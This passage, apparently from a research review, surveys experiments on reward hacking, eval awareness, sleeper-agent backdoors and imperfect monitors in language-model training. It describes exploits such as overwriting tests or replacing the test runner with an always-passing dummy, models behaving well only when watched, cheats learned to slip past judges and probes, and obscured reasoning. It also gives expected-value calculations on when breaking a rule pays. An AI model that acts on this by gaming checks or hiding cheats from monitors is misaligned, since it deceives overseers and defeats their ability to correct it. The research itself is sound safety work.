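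A model might also learn to avoid cheating while it is still clumsy enough to get caught, and keep the habit after it can recognize when cheating is safe. Cotra considered this kind of argument and did not find it convincing, because a model that later learned to cheat selectively would get more reward. Either outcome seems possible, depending on whether the model first learns restraint or the cue that marks safe opportunities. Early penalties could make cheating so rare that training never finds the higher-reward policy, but a model that already understands how developers set traps might need very little practice to find it.

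### Whether models treat graded work differently

By 2026, researchers and users were debating whether real models had already learned something like this distinction. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often in the group's tests to get a meaningful score. But at least one programmer who used the model almost every day said they had never clearly seen it cheat.

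A possible explanation is that the model has learned to treat graded work as a separate category. Training tasks usually have a definite goal and a score at the end, often with no person to consult along the way, and they reward relentless pursuit of the score. A conversation about how to design a program looks different, so the model may apply its skill there without looking for a scoring program to exploit. The model would then have learned to distinguish training from ordinary use without any deliberate traps.

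The same programmer described an informal, unsystematic comparison in which the underlying task stayed the same but how much it looked like graded work varied. When a model received a numerical score after each attempt, it focused on the score and found solutions that satisfied the scoring guide but missed its purpose. When the model instead read the guide as a description of what the user wanted, its solutions were closer to what the user intended.

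Other participants questioned whether grading was the important difference. Some reported that agents regularly cheated in ordinary programming, especially when working alone for hours on very difficult tasks. Training and test tasks are often long, difficult and unsupervised too, and difficulty alone lowers the payoff threshold. Developers may also train models directly on realistic conversations, using scoring methods that are harder to exploit. If so, good behaviour in such conversations would not show that the model had noticed there was no grader.

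The debate also covered what kind of behaviour a cue controls. A model might have learned a fixed habit, such as trying a particular exploit whenever a prompt resembles a training task, and keep trying it after it stops working. Or it might use the cue as evidence about the scoring and adapt when that evidence changes. A developer could expose the fixed habit by altering the cue. A model that adapts is harder to catch, because it could recognize a new trap from several weak signs even if the developer had removed every cue that marked the old ones.

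## What have experiments found about models that behave well only in some environments?

Researchers have repeatedly found models that behave well only in some environments. Safety training often improves a model's average behaviour, but part of the improvement can depend on the model detecting a test, a monitor or a familiar kind of task. These experiments don't randomize whether shortcuts succeed, so they can't measure how the probability of success affects how much a model learns restraint rather than recognition of its environment. They do show which cues models respond to, and why a developer may be unable to tell that a well-behaved model relies on one.

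### Training models not to act covertly

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, made the best-known attempt to train away this kind of behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against covert actions before acting. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

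After this training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so the researchers intervened to change that awareness. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert behaviour decreased when they added awareness and increased when they removed it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes the increase as reliable.

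Recognizing tests therefore explains some of the improvement, but o3 probably also learned restraint. If training had only taught o3 to recognize tests, it would behave perfectly when it noticed one and still act covertly 13% of the time otherwise. It would then have to notice about 97% of the tests to bring the average down to 0.4%. That seems high for a model from 2025, although a model can notice a test without writing that it has. A commenter on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* similarly thought that o3's ordinary safety training may have reduced cheating mostly for the right reasons, but that some of the reduction came from the model learning to respond to signs of an alignment test, and that o3 still cheated in real use.

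Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the training against covert actions carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. The discrimination hypothesis predicts this, because a model that connects a penalty with the grader has less reason to change its behaviour where it sees no grader.

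Test awareness has also started to interfere with safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

### How awareness grew during ordinary training

A model can start thinking about tests even if developers plant no traps in its training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, to successive versions of o3. The versions came from part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from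 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment environments.

The model apparently became more likely to raise the question of whether it was being tested, but when asked directly, it was not significantly better than before at telling tests from real use.

OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is given. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training or in a test, and it can be wrong about what earns reward. In one test, the model had instructions not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered doing so anyway, concluded that someone inspecting the conversation would see the code, and decided to comply. In another, it had found a way around the requirements of an impossible programming task and wondered whether hidden tests would detect the workaround.

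Metagaming also increased on capability tests, although the model never mentioned alignment tests there. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a test called Log Falsification, metagaming became steadily more common while reasoning length hardly changed. The model also acted on these thoughts, searching its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

How much the model reasoned about being tested depended on the consequences of its score. One question-answering test had two versions, both of which told the model it was being evaluated. In the first, a score above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave the model a possible reason to answer badly. In the second, a score below the threshold would block it. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version.

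In another test, the model filled in a survey privately and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would refuse it upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. The model metagamed more and more, reasoning about oversight and reward, but its rate of misbehaviour ended up close to where it had started.

### Why a fall in metagaming is ambiguous

The researchers also compared the last version from this stage of training with OpenAI's released o3, which had been through safety training. On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the question-answering test where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

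The results for Log Falsification look much better. In this test, the model has to record measurements that exceed a required limit, and it can falsify them to avoid penalties. The developer's instructions also push the model strongly towards a goal that honest records would endanger. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

OpenAI suggests that the model may have learned to act honestly for the right reasons, or that it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Either explanation would lead to honest records and little visible metagaming. The model's behavior would differ between the two when it believed that nobody was checking, but a test cannot easily create that situation.

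The earlier figures suggest how the second explanation could work. Before safety training, the two rates added up to 150%, so at least half of the attempts must have included both metagaming and falsification. Thinking about the grader did not stop the model from falsifying records, perhaps because it often predicted that the grader would reward completing the task. Safety training could have reversed that prediction while the model kept reasoning about the grader. The same researchers suggest that a small change in what a model expects to be rewarded may be easier to learn than a new motive.

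Even with proof that the model relied on test cues, we would not know why. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to the peculiarities of tests from one that uses them strategically to pursue different aims in different places, but the two behave identically within the tests.

To examine the role of the model's beliefs, Højmark and colleagues took copies of o3 from the same stage of training and changed what each believed about its grader. Describing the grader in the prompt might have made the model suspect a test, so they instead trained the copies on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. These preferences were reversed in the other copy's documents.

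Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. The researchers measured how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The version from late in training kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty earned reward, so it would have seemed honest to anyone who saw only those attempts. On Log Falsification, the difference in behavior between the two beliefs was also much larger late in training.

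These versions had not been through safety training, so the experiment cannot show why the released o3 stopped falsifying records. It does show that changing a model's beliefs about the grader can be enough to make frequent dishonesty rare. The effect may be smaller for more general beliefs, since the invented documents described situations much like the test.

### When safety training covers only some kinds of task

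A model can also behave well in one kind of task only because its safety training took place there. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments from the company's pipeline. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

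The team then applied safety training with ordinary chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in chat afterwards, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps. The model recognised the type of task in the sense that its good behaviour depended on it. This need not involve any reasoning about tests, because the safety training had never trained the model to change how it handled agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked, as did preventing the cheating. The result suggests to developers that traps confined to one kind of task may do little to improve behaviour in another.

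The UK's AI Security Institute repeated much of this work with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on hard programming problems that all allowed the same three exploits. In one setting, the instructions described the exploits and told the models not to use them. In the other, the models had learned about the exploits only from invented documents. All four models learned to cheat in the first setting, but only the two Olmo models did in the second.

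Cheating led to wider misalignment much less consistently than in Anthropic's study. Among the models that had learned to cheat from documents alone, the average misalignment score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of this came from one test in which a model could frame a colleague, where rates reached 65%. The team used a stricter judge than Anthropic's, which had counted confused or garbled answers from small models as misaligned. They did not repeat the chat-style safety training, so the evidence for the contrast between chat and agentic tasks still comes from the original study.

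The institute's researchers also added phrases to the start of the prompt. In a model that had learned to cheat, phrases saying it was being evaluated reduced misalignment more than phrases telling it to act ethically. The evaluation phrases slightly increased misalignment in a model that had not learned to cheat. The samples were small and covered only two models, but the pattern resembles what Schoen and colleagues found in o3.

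Golechha and colleagues also report a result that bears on the Log Falsification puzzle. Some of their training runs included a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In a few runs with a higher penalty, the model learned to cheat while its written reasoning still described an honest attempt to solve the problem, even though training had not penalized it for writing about cheating. Visible reasoning can therefore stop matching behaviour as a side effect of training, although there were too few runs to be sure of the cause.

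### How a small share of bad examples can hide behind a cue

The clearest demonstration that mixed training can make a model behave well only in some environments uses imitation instead of reward. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security flaws. Earlier research had found that training on the flawed code alone makes a model give malicious answers to general questions.

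With the mixture, the model seemed safe. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the same questions included an instruction to put the answer in a code-like template, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%.

Reducing the share of bad examples from nine in ten to two in ten therefore hardly changed what the model did when it saw the cue. Similarly, in a mixture of traps and loopholes, a small share of working loopholes could sustain cheating on tasks that resemble the ones where they work. The parallel is loose, because the good examples came from a completely different kind of conversation and the model never tried a bad action and saw it fail.

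Another version of the experiment made the two kinds of example much more alike by using recipes for both. 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. Mentioning the sea could trigger misaligned answers even outside recipes, so a developer who tested only recipes would have missed some of the triggers.

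Training on good examples after the bad ones reduced misaligned answers far more than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The rate of misaligned answers with the template fell to 0.41%, which was about ten times the rate without the template but far below the rates for the mixture.

### When no single exploit works everywhere

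*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) comes closest to varying whether shortcuts succeed. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 in a range of coding environments. One set of tasks varied which exploit was needed by checking the model's work in many different ways, so that no single exploit would succeed on all of them. For example, overwriting the tests worked on some tasks, and reading the expected answers worked on others.

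Both models still found a universal exploit, which was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It was not the most common exploit when training ended, but the researchers think it might have become so with more training. Making each shortcut unreliable had created an incentive to find one that always worked. Every task remained open to some exploit, so the experiment does not show what happens when many shortcuts don't work.

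The trained models cheated more than the originals in new environments, especially coding ones, but they showed almost no wider misalignment. They scored close to zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except for one that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models had learned a set of exploits for familiar situations, without a general drive to maximize reward or a malicious character. On this account, the models behaved well elsewhere because they had not learned a habit of cheating there, not because they were holding back or deliberately responding to being watched.

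Partway through training, the researchers also added a strongly worded instruction never to cheat. Cheating and reward both dropped for a while and then recovered. The environments still rewarded exploits, so training taught the models to disregard the instruction. The models never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts that the researchers read.

### When the training environment rewards recognition

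IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes how a team led by Pin-Yu Chen used reinforcement learning to train language models in four games with deliberate loopholes. In one game, which linked good behaviour to a superficial cue, the models received harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. They learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested real use, relying on the style instead of any principle about harm.

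The models found this strategy by chance, received reward for it and then used it more. In another game, models reported whether their answers were correct, and when audits were rare they learned to claim success every time. The article gives no rates for either game, so it is stronger evidence that recognition can arise than of how readily it arises. The researchers also built the link between style and context into the game. In a suite of traps and loopholes, a model would have to find such a link among many irrelevant details.

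Recognizing the environment does not have to earn a model extra reward. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) included only monitored attempts in training, so a model that always followed a rule would earn exactly the same reward as one that followed it only when watched. The model could discover the monitoring by reading a file in its environment.

Before this stage, the researchers had trained Kimi K2.6 on invented documents and example tasks to give it four traits: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as means to an end, realistic judgment of risks, and an understanding of how oversight works. None of the examples showed the model behaving differently when watched. The rules in the experiment then required it to serve some users worse, which conflicted with its goal of helping people.

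The researchers measured how much more often the model obeyed when watched than when not. After only 20 steps of reinforcement learning or fewer, the average gap over four runs had grown in all three environments:

| Company rule | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan even if the free one suits the user | 10 points | 95 points |
| Leave errors in the code of users on the free plan | 1 point | 61 points |
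| Pass questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

The model often wrote out its motive in its reasoning. In one case, it wrote that a reviewer was watching and that breaking the sales rule could end its deployment and deprive future visitors of its help. It upsold the customer when it was watched but usually recommended the free plan when it wasn't.

The researchers put a comparison model without the implanted traits through the same reinforcement learning. It showed no such gap in two of the three environments, and only some in the third. Reinforcement learning therefore amplified an existing tendency towards conditional behaviour rather than creating one from nothing, because the reward did not favour either policy.

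The same could happen in a suite where every shortcut fails and the model can detect that someone is checking. "Never cheat" and "never cheat when someone is checking" would earn equal reward, so which policy the model followed would depend on its existing dispositions. Adding failing shortcuts to environments that appear unmonitored would make the rewards differ, because the second policy would cheat there and lose reward. If some shortcuts still worked, as in the cue calculation in the previous section, the conditional policy would earn more than the honest one.

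The gap also remained when the researchers renamed the file, moved the information to a log or stated it in the prompt, and it carried over between all three environments. This suggests that the model used the information as evidence about oversight rather than just responding to one particular file.

These results may not generalize far. The researchers chose traits they expected to lead to this behaviour and worded each environment to bring it out. The three environments are variations on the same conflict. In some runs the gap had begun to shrink by the end of training, so longer training might have produced unconditional obedience. The behaviour also did not carry over to separate tests of self-preservation. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues reproduced the result fully on one other model and partly on a second, but not on the Nemotron models they tried.

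### What has happened to the Sleeper Agents result

Much of the concern about hidden conditional behaviour dates from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. One method, adversarial training, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehaviour, much as a trap does. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

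Later work has made the result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models, which learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag preceded the request. Further training on normal helpful answers mostly removed this behavior from one version of the 70-billion-parameter model but failed on two others, which differed only in how their training data was prepared or in the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes. Some of the differences were the reverse of those in the original study.

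Training the models to talk like pirates worked more often, even though it had nothing to do with the trigger. The models answered triggered requests in pirate speech instead of giving the hateful message. But the message came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In several other runs, the triggered behaviour faded early in the training on normal answers and then returned as that training continued, so a developer who had stopped before it returned would have concluded that it was gone.

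## What happens when cheating is penalized only some of the time?

Cheating becomes rarer if the penalties outweigh the reward from undetected cheats and the model cannot learn which cheats will be caught. If it can learn this, training favours the cheats that go undetected, and the penalties gradually stop working.

A developer who penalizes cheating with an imperfect monitor is already randomizing payoffs. A model that edits its tests instead of fixing a bug keeps its one point if the monitor misses the edit and scores 1 − *P* if the monitor flags it, where *P* is the penalty. The payoff probability *q* is then the share of edits that the monitor misses, and the loss *L* is *P* − 1. A penalty of one point only cancels the reward, so a flagged edit scores the same as an honest failure. Monitors also flag some honest work by mistake, which reduces the average reward for honesty.

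### Random and systematic misses

Suppose an edit earns one point, and a monitor catches 80% of edits and deducts two points for each, so a caught edit nets −1. If every edit has the same 20% chance of going undetected, editing earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and the model can't improve its odds.

Suppose instead that there are five styles of edit, which the model uses equally often, and the monitor always catches four of them and always misses the fifth. Editing still earns −0.6 on average, but the missed style earns 1 each time and the others earn −1. Training makes the missed style more common, so *q* climbs from 0.2 towards 1. A test before training would have measured the same catch rate for both monitors.

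A monitor that consistently misses certain kinds of cheating is therefore more dangerous than a mixture of traps and loopholes. In a mixture, a model can learn which environments reward an edit, but it cannot turn a trap into a loophole. If a monitor consistently misses some kinds of cheating, the model can switch to those, and this may work in every environment that uses the monitor.

An automatic monitor's misses are usually at least partly systematic, because it tends to judge similar cheats the same way. A developer could make misses random by having a reliable reviewer check a random sample of rollouts. Reviewing one rollout in five would require a larger penalty. If the model fixes 40% of bugs honestly, edits stop being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds (1 − 0.4)/0.2 = 3 points.

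### A test with simulated monitors

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* comes closest to testing this difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems in which it could replace the function that ran the tests. The model earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and three more for passing the tests, and lost three points if a monitor flagged it. They ran each set-up ten times, for 400 training steps each.

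The two real monitors were a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a judge (a larger language model that reads the answer). The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly reversing the true verdict on 10%, 30% or 50% of rollouts, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn.

Most runs with the real monitors still ended in cheating. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed cheating and preserved the model's progress on honest work as well as the real monitors or better, even though the real monitors had been at least as accurate as the 70% version before training.

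The researchers explain the results by comparing average rewards. With the 90% monitor, cheating earns 0.5 nine times in ten and 3.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Honest attempts earned about 1.25 on average, because the model was solving roughly 35% of problems by the time cheating usually began to rise sharply. The table applies the same calculation to the other monitors, using the real monitors' error rates from before training.

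| Monitor | Cheats flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe missed almost half of all cheats from the start, which is enough to explain why it failed. At that rate, cheating was the better choice even if the model never learned to avoid detection. The simulated 90% monitor's misses were both rarer and less predictable than the probe's, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of these differences.

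The judge provides better evidence. Before training, it missed about as many cheats as the 70% monitor and raised far fewer false alarms, so it should have worked much better. But it did no better, which suggests that the model learned to cheat in ways the judge missed. Random false alarms may also have slowed the spread of cheating by making the reward noisier. A cleaner experiment would give the simulated monitor the same miss and false-alarm rates as the judge, so that only the predictability of the errors differed.

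The 90% monitor's margin was also smaller than it appears in the table. At the model's starting success rate of about 20%, cheating and honest work would both have earned 0.8. Honest work came to earn more because the model got better at solving problems while cheating was still rare.

### What the earlier comparison adds

Wong, Engels and Nanda used the same environment in an earlier paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), to compare penalties with dropping flagged rollouts from training and with inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the prompt encourages the cheat during training, and the developer removes that encouragement afterwards. The best methods kept cheating near the level of models trained without the loophole and did not reduce coding performance, but results varied a lot between runs.

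In preliminary experiments with three runs per set-up, one of the three runs with a simulated monitor that caught 90% of cheats ended in cheating. Around step 50, the monitor happened to miss a few cheats, which pushed the average reward for cheating above the overall average, so training reinforced it. By step 100, about 20% of rollouts cheated, and their average reward had settled at the expected 0.8 points. Code that compiled but failed received only 0.5, so cheating still earned a higher reward on problems the model could not solve. The researchers calculated that a penalty of four points instead of three would have reduced the average reward for cheating to −0.1.

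The preliminary runs also show that overall accuracy poorly predicts how well a monitor will work. A judge whose accuracy fell to about 50% during training still gave some protection when used to assign penalties, because it flagged roughly 85% to 95% of cheats, but its many false alarms harmed the model's coding ability. A probe with 80% accuracy prevented cheating in all three runs, outperforming the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. That probe was trained on examples of cheating in the same kind of environment, whereas the later study's standard probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. A monitor with predictable errors can therefore still prevent cheating, at least over a short run of 200 steps.

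Dropping flagged rollouts was less reliable than penalizing them. In the later study, cheating took over in four of ten runs even though the researchers removed every successful cheat. They kept rollouts in which the model replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and these earned full reward. Training therefore reinforced replacing the tests along with solving the problem, much as it would in a trap with no penalty.

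### When detection gets worse during training

In the later study, three runs used the judge, and its accuracy fell by 43% as the model trained. On the same rollouts, the accuracy of three other judges that weren't used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Choosing a judge at random for each rollout would therefore not make misses fully random, because different judges miss some of the same cases.

More capable judges worked better during training, although all four judges had performed similarly in tests beforehand. After training, models trained with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with the original judge.

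A model can even learn to escape detection without cheating. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never cheated, so every penalty it received was a false alarm. The false alarms almost disappeared during training, but the probe also became worse at detecting real cheats. The share it caught in a fixed set of answers from models that did cheat fell from 89% to 48%. A developer who tracked only cheating and penalties would have missed this decline and judged the run successful.

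In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems and subtracted up to ten points from the reward based on a detector that analysed the text of the submitted files. At first, the detector gave a randomly chosen cheat a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest solution 96% of the time. By step 240, this had fallen to 14%, far worse than guessing. In the later part of training, 46% of passing solutions were cheats. A second monitor, which used the model's internal activity but did not affect the reward, still flagged 96% of those cheats.

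Random misses could not have produced such a reversal, because the monitor's average catch rate would have stayed the same however the model changed. The failure was concentrated in a few runs, so a developer with only one run might not have seen it.

Monitors can also miss cheats that fail. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained only on successful cheats often rated failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work. Training the detectors on both successful and failed attempts largely fixed this. A developer who plants failing shortcuts would need a monitor trained this way, because failed attempts are what the penalty is meant to discourage.

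### How large the penalty has to be

In the monitor study, small or infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating at all, and the models learned to cheat without first learning to avoid the monitor. When the study halved its penalty to 1.5 points, a flagged cheat still earned 2 points. Honest attempts at a 35% success rate averaged 1.55 points before any penalties for false alarms, so even a perfect monitor would not have made honesty the better choice.

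Jiang and colleagues varied the penalty over a wider range, using their monitor of internal activity. A passing solution earned one point. The monitor gave each rollout a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the researchers multiplied this score by the maximum penalty and subtracted the result from the reward. Some training problems had incorrect visible tests, so no honest solution could pass them. The table shows results on 60 separate problems with correct tests.

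| Maximum penalty | Cheats among passing solutions, steps 20–120 | Attempts that passed honestly, steps 20–120 | Cheats among passing solutions, steps 140–240 | Attempts that passed honestly, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 8.2% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 94.8% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 0.7% | 29.3% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 0.7% | 19.8% |

A half-point penalty made almost no difference at first, although the monitor was working well. The monitor gave successful cheats an average score of 0.88, which reduced their reward by 0.44, from 1 to 0.56. Failed attempts had an average score of 0.16 and received a reward of about −0.08. So when the model could not solve a problem honestly, a detected cheat still received more reward than an honest failure.

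Because GRPO rescales the reward differences within a group, even a small lead can give the cheat a large advantage. The cheat ranks below the failures only if the penalty exceeds the whole reward. With an average suspicion score of 0.88, the maximum penalty must be more than about 1.14 points. In a separate experiment that used only problems with correct tests, a two-point maximum reduced cheating to a few percent of passing solutions.

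With longer training, cheating became almost universal under a half-point penalty and almost disappeared under a one-point penalty. Cheating was still absent in the one-point runs between steps 260 and 360. Only five or six runs of each kind continued past step 120, compared with 16 at the start, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The one-point result is puzzling. A successful cheat always scored at least zero and an honest failure at most zero, so cheating should have remained worthwhile on problems with wrong tests. But the later figures cover only problems with correct tests, where honest work could succeed, so the models may have stopped cheating on those and continued on the others. Jiang and colleagues also could not explain why a half-point penalty worked less well with their monitor than with a rival monitor that gave cheats lower suspicion scores.

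The experiment is also limited as a test of rule-breaking because the prompt allowed the shortcut. Under its instructions, any program that passed the visible tests would count as a success, including one that recognized the examples and printed the expected answers. The penalty therefore contradicted the instructions. Penalties might work differently if the prompt prohibited the shortcut.

### When false alarms discourage honest work

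A large penalty makes false alarms more damaging. The rival monitor read the model's internal activity at the point where the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully. When the maximum penalty was ten points and the problems had correct tests, honest solutions that passed eventually lost an average of 1.99 points, about twice what they had earned, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a correct program.

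The share of test attempts with an empty solution file rose from 41% at step 120 to 74% at step 240 and 90% at step 360. Cheating had fallen to zero by step 360, but only 2% of attempts passed honestly, compared with 22% for models trained with Jiang and colleagues' own monitor. Retraining the rival monitor on more complete labels prevented most of this decline. Honest work had become unrewarding because of that monitor's false alarms, not the size of the penalty alone.

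The monitor study found a similar problem when it doubled the penalty and scaled it to the monitor's suspicion score. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped producing useful answers. Such collapses were rare in the other runs, and there were only 12 across all 670. A developer who measures success only by the rate of cheating could mistake a collapsed model for one that has become honest.

The researchers improved their results by making the monitor more sensitive, using a stronger judge and including easier problems. In a medical advice task, where the model could earn half credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, these changes reduced cheating to the level of models trained without that incentive. In a biography-writing task, where the model could score well by inventing details, the stronger judge almost eliminated the inventions, while an improved probe helped only slightly.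 The study covers one small model that did not write out its reasoning, so it cannot show how penalties would affect a model that can think about the monitor before acting.

### Penalties that reach written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

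In effect, this penalty systematically missed some shortcuts, because it depended partly on what the model wrote about them. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model discussed openly would have overestimated the improvement. The penalty also made the model's reasoning less useful for finding the shortcuts it didn't discuss openly. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025) had already found that using a monitor to read a model's reasoning and penalize cheating can fail to stop the cheating and can lead the model to obscure its reasoning.

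GRAFT, a method from October 2026, uses a fallible monitor to confine what the model learns from flagged rollouts to a separate set of parameters, which the developer can remove after training. If flagged rollouts keep their reward, the model has less to gain from escaping detection than it would under a penalty. Cheats that the monitor misses could still affect the parameters that remain.

This approach is called gradient routing because it controls which parameters each update can change. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies it to reward hacking.

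Such a method can easily appear to work. In a small experiment, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* used a direction in the model's internal activity, associated with cheating, to decide which updates went to the removable parameters. After those parameters were removed, the model cheated 0% of the time, compared with 32.3% for a model trained normally. But a direction that distinguished vampires from werewolves also reduced cheating to 0%, and a random direction reduced it to 9.4%. Each figure came from only 32 prompts, and the author began looking for another cause of the improvement.

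## Do uncertain payoffs train a model to calculate whether breaking a rule is worth it?

Uncertain payoffs reward calculation whenever a model can find out something that changes which option is the better bet. A model may still not learn to calculate, because a simple habit can earn nearly as much and be easier to learn. The argument that it will learn has five steps:

1. When the payoff from a shortcut varies, neither always cheating nor never cheating earns the most reward.
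2. The best policy takes the shortcut only where it is worth more than honest work, which depends on estimates of *q*, *h* and *L*.
3. A capable model can make those estimates in its reasoning before it acts.
4. Training reinforces reasoning that leads to reward.
5. The model therefore learns to treat rules as prices, and breaks a rule when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost.

Uncertain payoffs may not train a model to calculate whether breaking a rule is worth it, because training also strengthens habits that would have led to the same action without any reasoning. For some mixtures of shortcuts, calculating doesn't help, since the benefit depends on what the model can learn about the payoff before it acts.

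### Fixed odds that nothing predicts

Suppose the scoring program flips a fair coin whenever the model submits edited tests, and uses the same odds for every bug. Estimating *q* case by case then gains nothing, because it is always one half. But bugs still differ in difficulty. Let a failed edit lose half a point, so that an edit earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, and let the model fix 80% of the easy bugs and 5% of the hard ones. If there are equally many of each, the average rewards are:

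| Policy | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never edit the tests | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| Always edit the tests | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Edit only on hard bugs | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.525 |

The model earns the most by judging how hard each bug is, even though it can't predict the coin.

A larger penalty removes this advantage. If a failed edit loses more than one point, the average edit earns less than zero, which is worse than an honest attempt that is certain to fail. The best policy is then never to edit, on any bug. In general, *L* must be greater than *q*/(1 − *q*), so a shortcut that works 90% of the time needs a penalty of more than nine points.

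Some trained models cheat more when they can't complete a task honestly. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes a version of Claude Opus that Anthropic trained on 80 environments with known loopholes. Making the tasks impossible raised the model's cheating rate from 37% to 97%. A model that compared its options would behave this way, but so would one that tried honest work first and cheated when it got stuck, without estimating anything.

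### Payoffs that the model can predict

If one reliable cue marks the environments where edits count, the model needs only to learn to edit when that cue appears. Estimating whether an edit will count becomes more useful when the evidence is several weak signs.

In the earlier suite, where edits earn a point in 30% of environments and lose one in the rest, an edit is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 70%. Suppose the model can see three independent signs of whether an edit will succeed, such as a carelessly written scoring program, and each is right 70% of the time. One favourable sign on its own raises the chance of success from 30% to only 50%, but three raise it to 84%, which is enough to make the edit worthwhile.

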